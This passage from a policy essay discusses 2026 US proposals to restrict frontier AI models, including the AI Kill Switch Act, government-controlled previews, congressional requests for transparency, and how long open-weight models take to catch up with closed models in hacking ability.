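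The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Developers of hosted models mostly have this ability already. No developer has it for downloaded copies, so the Act would either ban powerful open-weight models or leave them out, depending on how strictly it is read.

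### Arguments for and against early restriction

A developer that has waited too long can still release its model, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published. This argument is weaker for hosted models, which the developer can shut off, but restricting access early still disrupts fewer people than restricting it late.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how errors by developers, distributors and governments across a model's life could contribute to such an attack, and which would matter most. In an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper predicted that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a hosted frontier model with poor safeguards. No such attack has happened, so this is a judgment,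 but it fits the evidence that attackers can switch to models with weaker safeguards. It also suggests that governments can restrict the wrong model. The US government took its most drastic step so far against Fable 5, one of the two models that withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks.

OpenAI argues that government-controlled previews should not become the long-term default, because they keep the best tools from developers, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. If open-weight models match a new closed model's hacking ability about five months after it is ready, defenders excluded from a 25-day preview lose about a sixth of their time to prepare. Participants lose none, so a preview also gives a few selected organizations an advantage over everyone else. Governments could reduce the harm to excluded defenders by choosing participants who maintain widely used software, because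 their fixes protect others.

Governments may also restrict access on thin evidence, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Six days after the June order, four members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority and provide its technical evaluations (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

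Several of these critics wanted the powers made clearer without being weakened. Schiff later proposed licensing, and Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who both questioned the June order, sponsored the original FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. In a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), FAR.AI and other signatories asked the Senate for binding standards and independent testing before both internal and external use. FAR.AI's leaderboard could inform such standards. Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this bill could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

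New powers may also come too late for the models that prompted them. Apart from its emergency orders, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, they will match today's best closed models 11 to 14 months before those measures take effect, even if Congress passes the bill tomorrow.
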